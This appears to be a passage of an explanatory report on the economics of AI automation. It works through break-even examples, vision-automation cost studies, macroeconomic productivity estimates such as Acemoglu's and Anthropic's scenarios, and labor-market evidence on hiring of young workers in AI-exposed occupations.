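Suppose a firm handles 20,000 supplier invoices a year. AI saves 6 minutes on each one, but checking its output takes 2, so the firm saves 4 minutes per invoice. At $40 an hour, that is worth about $2.67 per invoice, or $53,300 a year. The system costs $0.50 per invoice to run, or $10,000 a year. It also cost $150,000 to build, which the firm spreads over three years at $50,000 a year. The firm therefore loses about $6,700 a year. With 100,000 invoices a year and the same system, it would gain about $167,000 a year.

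The firm breaks even at about 23,100 invoices. Changing one assumption at a time moves that point by very different amounts:

| Change | Invoices a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 23,100 |
| The AI costs nothing to run | 18,800 |
| Checking takes 4 minutes instead of 2 | 60,000 |
| Building costs $30,000 instead of $150,000 | 4,600 |

In this example, a free model would lower the break-even point by only about a fifth, so cheaper AI matters much less than cheaper integration or quicker checking. If checking took 5 minutes and 15 seconds, the time saved would only just cover the running cost, and the system would never pay for itself, however many invoices it processed.

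Running costs matter more for long projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 and the median freelancer's price was $200.

The result also depends on what an hour of work costs the employer. Benefits and other costs add about 45% to the wages US employers pay. If the firm saved those costs too, each hour saved would be worth about $58, and the firm with 20,000 invoices would gain about $17,000 instead of losing money. All these figures assume that the firm can turn the saved time into money.

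### Why shared products change the result

The building cost is the same for a small firm and a large one. It adds $2.50 to each invoice for a firm that processes 20,000 invoices a year and $0.50 for one that processes 100,000. A software vendor can spread the cost over more invoices by selling one system to many small firms.

If 50 firms with 20,000 invoices each shared the $150,000 system, each would pay $1,000 a year toward building it. If each also spent $30,000 over three years connecting the system to its own records, it would gain about $32,000 a year, minus the vendor's profit, even though it would have lost money building the system alone.

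### Computer vision as an early test

The first detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to a whole country was about computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated which vision tasks US firms could profitably hand over to a machine:

1. They went through O*NET by hand and found 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming, such as inspecting products for defects.
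2. They surveyed people familiar with each job about how accurate a worker had to be.
3. They estimated the cost of a system that was just as accurate. Engineering came to $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, with data and computing on top.
4. They compared that cost with what firms of different sizes would pay people to do the task over five years.

The vision tasks that firms would find worth automating account for only 23% of the pay for all vision tasks. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay in the businesses studied, so the ones worth automating account for about 0.4% of all pay.

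Their example of a small bakery shows why the share is so low. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a bakery with five bakers could save at most $14,000 a year by automating this task. On the same cost assumptions, a system has to replace roughly $630,000 of labor a year to cover the engineering costs alone.

The 23% depends heavily on those assumptions. It rises to 49% in a "bare-bones" case, where data and computing are free and a small engineering team costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year. If one system could do each task for the whole country, the figure would rise to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors would reach that scale soon, because signing up many separate firms is slow and expensive, and firms may not want to share their data. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers predicted that firms would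 first automate what already pays, and that progress would then slow until costs fell or business models changed.

A follow-up study let firms automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, found that firms building their own systems would automate 10.8% of vision-task pay, and most of that would be partial automation. (The two studies use different cost models, so the drop from 23% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive.)

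Partial automation often pays best because the last gains in accuracy are the most expensive. In one example, a small model that sorts images into two categories replaces 80% of the labor, while a model 20 times larger, trained on four times as much data, replaces 91%. A firm may do better to keep the small model and have a person handle the remaining work.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their results support this mainly for firms that build systems alone. When firms in the same industry group share systems, the share of vision-task pay worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. With one system per task for the whole economy, the share reaches 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. These are upper limits, since the model treats a whole industry as one buyer.

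### Why language models may differ

Both vision studies use cost estimates from before 2024, when a firm usually had to train a model for its own task. Svanberg and colleagues expected the same economics to apply to language models, except that language skills transfer between settings better than vision skills do, and that firms often already have plenty of text, such as emails and customer chats. They still thought many firms would need to train models on specialized knowledge, such as details of their products.

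By 2026, a firm can often just give a general model the task and the relevant documents. The main set-up cost is then integration, so the bare-bones figure of 49% is probably a better starting point for office work than 23%. That figure is still only a rough guide, because nobody has repeated the full calculation for language tasks with current models and prices.

Svanberg and colleagues also doubted that general models would replace specialized ones, partly because they expected progress to slow. That now looks too pessimistic, given how quickly AI has improved at freelance projects that include design and video. But AI is still weak at reading images, so some vision tasks may still need specialized systems.

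### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

The 23% figure became influential because the economist Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate AI's effect on the whole US economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; working paper 2024) relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the productivity gain from a technology is roughly the share of the economy's tasks it affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

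Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that 23% of those would be profitable to automate:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of tasks

The average cost saving on those tasks was about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

This is the total gain over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It amounts to less than 0.07% a year.

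All three inputs now look low. The 20% comes from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Their broadest score, zeta, was already 47% with human raters, and much of the software assumed in that score now exists.

The 23% is the weakest input because Acemoglu took an estimate for custom-built vision systems and applied it to work that mostly involves language. Using 49% instead would raise the ten-year gain to 1.4%, and using 88% would raise it to 2.5%.

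The 14.4% comes from early trials in which AI saved workers about 27% of their time on average. It is lower than 27% because labor is only part of a task's cost. Acemoglu thought even this figure might be too high, since the trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he estimated a gain of under 0.53% after allowing for harder ones. His concern was reasonable in 2024, but firms can now buy much stronger AI than the trials used.

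Multiplying three averages also ignores that they are related. Firms will automate first where the saving is largest, so the saving on the profitable 4.6% of tasks is probably higher than the average for all exposed tasks.

The inputs are multiplied together, so small changes to each can produce a large change in the gain. If 47% of tasks are exposed, 49% of those are profitable to automate, and the cost saving doubles to about 29%, the gain is 6.6% over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Doubling the cost saving would mean cutting labor time by about half, the reduction assumed in the definition of exposure. None of these values is extreme, although it may be optimistic to expect all three at once.

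*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, reviews the four ways Acemoglu says AI could affect productivity. Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate covers two of them, automation and making people more productive at the tasks they keep. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, and new tasks and products. Those effects are much harder to estimate, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are close to zero over ten years.

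### Higher estimates

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula but with different inputs, based on their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Their estimates ranged from 0.07, almost exactly Acemoglu's result, to 1.24.

Anthropic got a higher figure by estimating time savings from its own records. In November 2025, it had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. If the whole US economy adopted AI over ten years and the AI got no better, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, or 1.1 points to total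 factor productivity growth.

The second figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's. The 1.8 points imply that the tasks in Anthropic's sample account for roughly 11% of working time, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks. Most of the gap comes from using a time saving of 80% rather than the 27% found in the early trials.

That 80% is probably too high for finished work because it leaves out any time people spent checking or fixing Claude's output after the conversation ended. If checking took 20 minutes, a 90-minute task would take 38 minutes instead of 18, and the saving would fall from 80% to 58%. The growth estimate would drop by almost half, to about 1 percentage point a year, because the method uses logarithms. People also tend to use AI for work it does well, so the savings in these conversations may not apply every time someone does the same task.

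Claude's estimates of task length are somewhat informative. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. However, this tested only how well Claude estimates task length, not time saved.

Anthropic later made a different correction, for tasks that Claude fails to complete. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year, according to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* by the AI vendor Gend. Allowing for checking time as well would lower it further, and better AI would raise it. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those used in the original conversations.

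### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, economists at Anthropic published a model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for growth, wages and unemployment. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start with a formula much like Acemoglu's:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and d is the share of cases of those tasks in which people or firms actually use it. The gain each time they use it is a, measured in logarithms. The 0.6 is labor's share of income. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it in 40% of cases, and a is 0.45, which means 57% more output for the same cost:

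0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%

The full model adds investment and the time that displaced workers need to find new jobs. These are its main assumptions and results for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per case | 35% | 57% | Over 100% |
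| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI also attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital than it would have without AI.

In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's work and raises productivity by 0.7% by 2030. This is close to Acemoglu's estimate, which covers ten years. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, m, d and a each grow threefold at most, but their product grows twentyfold.

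Adoption matters as much as capability in this formula. If AI had the extreme scenario's capabilities but only the modest scenario's adoption, the productivity gain would be about 5% instead of 14%. Anton Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if "nobody uses it".

The model doesn't calculate whether automation pays for a particular firm. Integration costs affect its results only through the assumed rate of adoption, and checking costs affect them mainly through the assumed gain per case. A reader who thinks integration will stay expensive should choose a lower d, but the model doesn't show how much lower.

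The mid-2026 value of m is 14%, the average observed exposure, but the 2030 values come from the range of the 2023 feasibility ratings. Part of the assumed growth in AI's reach between 2026 and 2030 is therefore a change in what m measures.

Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

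In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing. The scenarios' effects on the whole economy may take longer to tell apart, since almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

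## Why do jobs not shrink in proportion to their automated tasks?

When AI lets people work faster, an employer can get the same output from fewer people or more output from the same people. The choice depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls, and also on what kind of work is left for people.

### How much more customers buy

Suppose AI doubles the speed of the tasks that fill 60% of a job's time. Those tasks now take 30% of the original time, and the others still take 40%. Each unit of output therefore needs 70% as much labor as before. If sales stayed the same, the firm would need 30% fewer hours of work.

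But if labor is the only cost and prices follow costs, the price also falls to 70% of its old level, and customers may buy more. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly they respond. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% price cut raises the amount sold by about 0.5%. If e is the same at every price, sales change by a factor of 0.7⁻ᵉ. Employment is the labor per unit times the number of units, so it changes by this factor:

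0.7 × 0.7⁻ᵉ = 0.7¹⁻ᵉ

| Elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | None |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

Imas gives a more extreme example in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers who each make one calculator a day become able to make ten each. The firm then needs only one worker if people want no more calculators than before, but it hires more workers if people buy more than ten times as many at the lower price.

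Elasticity probably varies a lot between kinds of work. A firm doesn't receive more invoices when matching them becomes cheaper, so demand for a bookkeeping clerk's work is probably inelastic (e below 1). Legal work might be more elastic. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans suggests that lawyers who no longer review routine documents could offer a better service at a lower price, and that better services can attract people who previously went without them.

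The example's most important omission is probably costs other than labor. If labor is only half of the firm's costs, the same time saving lowers the price by 15% instead of 30%. Employment then falls by 18% at an elasticity of 1 and by 11% at 1.5, and it rises only when the elasticity passes about 2.2. The AI and the checking also cost money, and a firm with few competitors may keep part of the saving as profit instead of cutting its price. On the other hand, the example ignores quality improvements, which could raise sales even at the old price. It also assumes that wages stay the same and that saving an hour on one task doesn't affect how well people do the others.

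### Tasks that depend on one another

In many jobs, one badly done task spoils the rest. A correct invoice is of little use if the clerk sends the payment to the wrong supplier. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs, building on a model of production from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

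Imas sets out the model step by step. A job has n tasks, and its output is the quality of each task multiplied together. The worker has h hours, and the quality of a task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Since all the tasks are alike, the worker divides the time equally:

output before = (a × h/n)ⁿ

The firm then automates k of the tasks with machines that deliver quality θ. The worker divides the same hours among the tasks that remain:

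output after = θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a clerk has five such tasks and a machine takes over one of them at the clerk's old quality, the other four each get 25% more time. Their quality rises by 25%, and output rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 times its old level. If the tasks did not affect one another, freeing a fifth of the clerk's time would raise output to only 1.25 times its old level. In the O-ring model, output rises as long as the machine does its task at more than about 41% of the clerk's quality.

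The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. A clerk with 25% more time to carry cash to the bank won't do it 25% better. If quality rose only with the square root of the time spent on a task, output would be about 1.6 times its old level.

Bottleneck tasks are those that still need a person and limit how much the whole job can speed up. In the O-ring model, partial automation can make these tasks more valuable and so raise the worker's pay. David Autor, one of the economists behind the 2003 task model, had made a similar argument in 2015, writing that jobs combine many essential inputs and that "improvements in one do not obviate the need for the other" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

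Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Their conclusion holds for the value of a worker's time, but the number of jobs still depends on demand. A firm with a fixed number of invoices may want fewer clerks because each has become more productive.

The model also predicts uneven adoption. Automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the next, so adopting several tools together can be worthwhile even when adopting any one of them alone is not. A firm might therefore change nothing for years while AI steadily improves, then reorganize a whole job at once.

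### Concentrated and widespread exposure

AI can affect two jobs very differently even if their average exposure is the same. Suppose AI can do two of the five tasks in one job and 40% of every task in another, so average exposure is 40% in both. Workers in the first job can move the time they save to the three tasks AI can't do, while every task in the second job needs less of workers' time.

The model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the occupation's average exposure to AI rises, but falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. The paper tests the model with data on US firms' exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023.

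Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast two technologies. Automatic switching took over the work of telephone operators, and demand for them fell sharply. A tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists would affect only a small part of their work, and might raise demand for economists by giving them more time for research.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used firms' past hiring from particular universities to isolate differences in AI use that are less likely to reflect current business conditions. Consistent with the model, AI strongly replaced labor in individual tasks, but the overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more people.

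This is better evidence than a model alone, but nearly all of it comes from before firms could use large language models. Earlier AI tended to do narrow tasks, such as predicting sales, so its effects were perhaps more concentrated than those of a system that can write, calculate and use office software. The adopting firms may also have grown partly by taking business from competitors, in which case their growth would overstate the gain for the whole economy.

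### Losing the easy tasks or the expert ones

Removing tasks also changes who can do a job. Autor and Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, define expert tasks as problem-solving and decision-making that require specialized knowledge and training. They predict that automating these tasks has the opposite effects from automating the easier ones.

Gans illustrates the theory with a bookkeeping clerk. If software takes over the clerk's routine entries, more of the remaining work is unusual cases and conversations with clients. Fewer people are qualified for the changed job, so wages can rise while employment falls. If technology instead removes the hardest part of a job, more people can do what is left, and employment can rise while wages fall.

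According to MIT Sloan, Autor and Thompson tracked the expertise required in more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found both patterns. Thompson's example of the second is taxi driving. Drivers once needed detailed knowledge of local streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable, and the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers." App-based ride services, which spread in the same period, surely account for part of the growth in drivers.

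The theory helps explain why exposure scores are hard to turn into forecasts. If two occupations each lose a quarter of their tasks, employment could grow in one and shrink in the other, and where it grows, existing workers may take a pay cut. The effects of language models are harder to predict than those of earlier office software because the models can take over both routine work and some expert work. Their effect on a lawyer's job depends on whether firms mainly use them to sort documents or to write legal arguments.

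### New tasks and the radiologist's job

AI also creates work. In a 2019 framework that Gans summarizes, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of technology. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect), and innovation creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). Employment depends on the balance between the two and on any growth in demand.

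Exposure scores count the tasks that AI might take over but not tasks that don't exist yet, because O*NET lists only tasks that people already do. This makes the scores a one-sided guide to future jobs. But too few new tasks may appear, displaced workers may be unable to do them, or AI may soon do them too.

Radiology is a popular test case because reading images looks like an obvious task for AI. Imas counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and says they help radiologists rather than replace them. In O-ring terms, the radiologist's judgment is the bottleneck. The tools typically handle routine pattern recognition, which leaves radiologists more time for difficult cases and for talking to patients.

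Radiology illustrates how a job can survive the automation of a central task. But a count of approved tools doesn't show how often hospitals use them, and Imas gives no employment figures for radiologists, so the count is weak evidence of how many radiologists hospitals will employ.

Hospitals can also change what a radiologist's job includes. Gans imagines a hospital where radiologists classify images and advise other doctors, while technical staff handle quality control and oversee the AI models. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine advising doctors and overseeing the AI in one broad job, or give the advising to a senior doctor and the oversight to a specialist. Either way, radiologists' skill at reading images may lose much of its market value, even if the number of jobs stays the same. A study that assumes fixed job descriptions would miss part of this change.

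### What happened at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's economists published an unusually detailed study of their own company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked.

According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), an article about the study, the researchers counted only sessions that an employee was directing, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week. Shorter waits apparently counted as agent hours. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so the ratio does not mean that AI did six-sevenths of the company's work.

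Employees produced more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts. Engineers submitted code changes at five times the rate of six months earlier, although the study warns that more code is not necessarily better code.

Human attention became the bottleneck. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

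The study also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is more than 6 million words, and a week has only 168 hours. Much of this text is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but employees still have to decide what they can safely skip.

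Junior staff at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The number of junior technical staff probably still grew, though much more slowly than the company. According to Token Runner, Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If all these changes happened over roughly the same period, a company of 100 employees with about 13 junior technical staff would have become one of 300 with about 24.

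The number of junior hires is less certain. Their share of technical hires fell by two-thirds, so technical hiring would have had to triple for Anthropic to hire as many juniors as before. Technical hiring did grow, but the company's overall growth doesn't show whether it tripled.

AI was probably one cause of the shift. In an April survey that Token Runner cites, roughly one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said that AI had reduced their hiring. But a company that triples in a year has little time to train people, so it might have preferred experienced candidates anyway.

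Managers also said they now cared more about judgment and the ability to work independently, and less about technical expertise and implementation. This only partly fits Autor and Thompson's theory. AI took over well-defined work that juniors used to do, which raised the standard for new hires. But it also seems to have made some specialist knowledge less valuable.

Some Anthropic employees moved to new tasks. One product design team used to write short text for the company's website. After AI took over that work in the spring, the team began writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

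Few employers resemble Anthropic, which makes the AI, has staff who feel pressure to use it for everything, and has seen demand for its products grow enormously. That demand can keep headcount rising even if each unit of output needs far less labor. An insurance company with steady sales could see the same gains in speed and employ fewer people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) also relays criticism from researchers quoted in the Guardian, who questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected share listing. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product transforms work, but it had little to gain from reporting that young people were getting a smaller share of its jobs.

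### If AI can also do the checking

At Anthropic, people remained necessary largely because they had to direct and check the agents. How long that lasts depends on how much checking machines can do. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates execution, which means producing a first version of some work, from evaluation, which means judging whether it is good enough to use. A simplified version of his formula gives the share of output that gets checked:

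checked share = m + (1 − m) × c

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, and c is the fraction of the remaining work that people have time to check. If m is 0.2 and c is 0.5, 60% of the work is checked. If AI then doubles output and the number of checkers stays the same, c falls to 0.25 and 40% of the work is checked. People who can judge the work become scarcer relative to output, and probably more valuable. If m is 1, however, machines check everything and the extra output creates no need for people.

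Li Gan assumes that some evaluation will always need people, for reasons such as liability and professional certification. This assumption is reasonable for prescribing drugs, where the law requires a responsible person, but less convincing for matching invoices, where an employer only needs the error rate to be low enough.

Hiring fewer juniors today could also make experienced human checkers scarce years from now, if people learn to judge work by first doing it themselves. Hochstein has the same worry about software engineers. Li Gan notes that this prediction is untested because the affected generation isn't senior yet.

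Bottleneck tasks, which still need a person, protect a job less as their number falls. Imas gives the example of a firm considering whether to spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that need a person, the firm saves some of that person's time, but if this is the last such task, it saves the whole wage. The incentive to automate is therefore strongest for the last remaining tasks, and a job whose pay has risen steadily could disappear quite suddenly.

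Jobs with few tasks are at risk sooner. Long-haul truck drivers mostly drive, while other people handle much of the loading and logistics. Management consultants do research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, and score much higher than drivers on exposure to language models. Imas argues that the driver may still be in more danger, because reliable self-driving trucks would remove nearly the whole job. This is consistent with the finding of Hampole and colleagues that concentrated exposure offsets losses, because concentration helps only if workers have enough other tasks to move to.

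Many jobs may be lost even if one bottleneck remains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." For everyone to keep the same hours, output would have to grow tenfold. Suppose the AI that does the other 90% costs a fifth as much as the whole job used to. Total cost and price both fall to 30% of their old levels. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales grow about sixfold and employment falls by 39%. If AI also takes over the last 10%, the job disappears however much sales grow.

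A job can disappear quickly even when work across the whole economy does not. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which accumulating data allows machines to take over more tasks. Under some conditions, the economy eventually becomes fully automated, but the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run. Output grows explosively in the meantime, while long-run wages stagnate.

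## What has happened to employment in exposed occupations?

Since late 2022, young people have had more trouble getting hired in the occupations most exposed to AI, though total employment in those occupations has kept growing. It is still unclear how much of this trouble AI has caused.

The newest US figures look somewhat worse than those from early 2026. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks payroll records monthly, reported in October that the decline in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had deepened. It also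 found faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

Another recent study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no such change. Unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job, did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These comparisons cover all recent graduates together, so steady hiring of nurses could hide a fall in hiring of junior programmers.

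### How researchers look for an effect

Most studies use the difference-in-differences method, with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Suppose employment starts at 100 in both exposed and other occupations, then falls to 89 in the exposed occupations and rises to 110 in the others. The effect is −11 − 10 = −21 points. Employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, since 89/110 is about 0.81.

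The method attributes the whole difference to AI, which is right only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. There are several reasons to doubt that they would have:

- US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates slow hiring more in some occupations than in others.
- Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back in 2022 and 2023.
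- Remote work is mostly possible in office jobs, and it may make firms less keen to hire beginners, perhaps because it's harder to train them at a distance.
- The pandemic disrupted the education of people who are now in their early twenties, which could matter most in jobs that need a degree.

Employment estimates also depend on how exposure is scored. Some have changed by a factor of about two when researchers used a different AI model to rate the tasks or took usage records from a different platform.

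### Young workers in US payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of an effect. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta scores from 2023.

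Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. These are the numbers in the example above, so the shortfall is 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different method that adjusts for events at each firm.)

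Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment among those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so the records show no broad loss of jobs.

The fall in employment among young workers came from reduced hiring. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been replacing their existing young staff with AI, that rate should have risen.

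Base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead report slower real wage growth in occupations with high AI use and no detectable effect on employment.

### Could something else explain the fall?

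Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences between them. For this they used firms with records going back to 2018. These are their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, with margins of error calculated from their standard errors:

| Adjusted for | Employment change relative to the least exposed fifth (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
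|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. Some of the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

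Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain much either. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. For the same reason, a 2022 US tax change that ended the immediate deduction of software development costs is unlikely to be the main cause.

The evidence on remote work is more mixed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. Fairlie and Wu also compared occupations, and report that unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work, not to AI exposure.

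Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, from −18 to −9, and with all three adjustments the result is compatible with no effect. But adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, so exposure and degree requirements overlap heavily. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is one of the ways it affects jobs, and −18 is the better estimate. The adjusted estimate is better if graduates' job prospects worsened for unrelated reasons.

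Trends before ChatGPT also complicate the comparison. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of an early-pandemic boom. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because relative employment was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level by late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years.

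AI is also a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of its start, since few firms could have reorganized their hiring around ChatGPT within months of its release. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update of the study found that with the broadest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab says other factors probably drove the earlier declines.

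The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's usage records, which cover only Claude, to separate automation from augmentation. Occupations with one standard deviation more automated use had about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4% lower employment among 26- to 30-year-olds, with smaller differences at older ages. More augmented use was not associated with significantly lower employment at any age. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

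### Does the result hold outside the payroll sample?

The 19% shortfall probably overstates what has happened nationwide. ADP's records overrepresent larger firms, and some young people may have found jobs in exposed occupations at firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the government's large American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the survey. The 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

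The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. They disagree mostly about education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell behind by 7 points in the payroll records but pulled ahead by about 25 in the survey. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which may account for part of the difference. The fall in office industries therefore looks real, but it's doubtful that young workers in exposed jobs have done equally badly in every industry.

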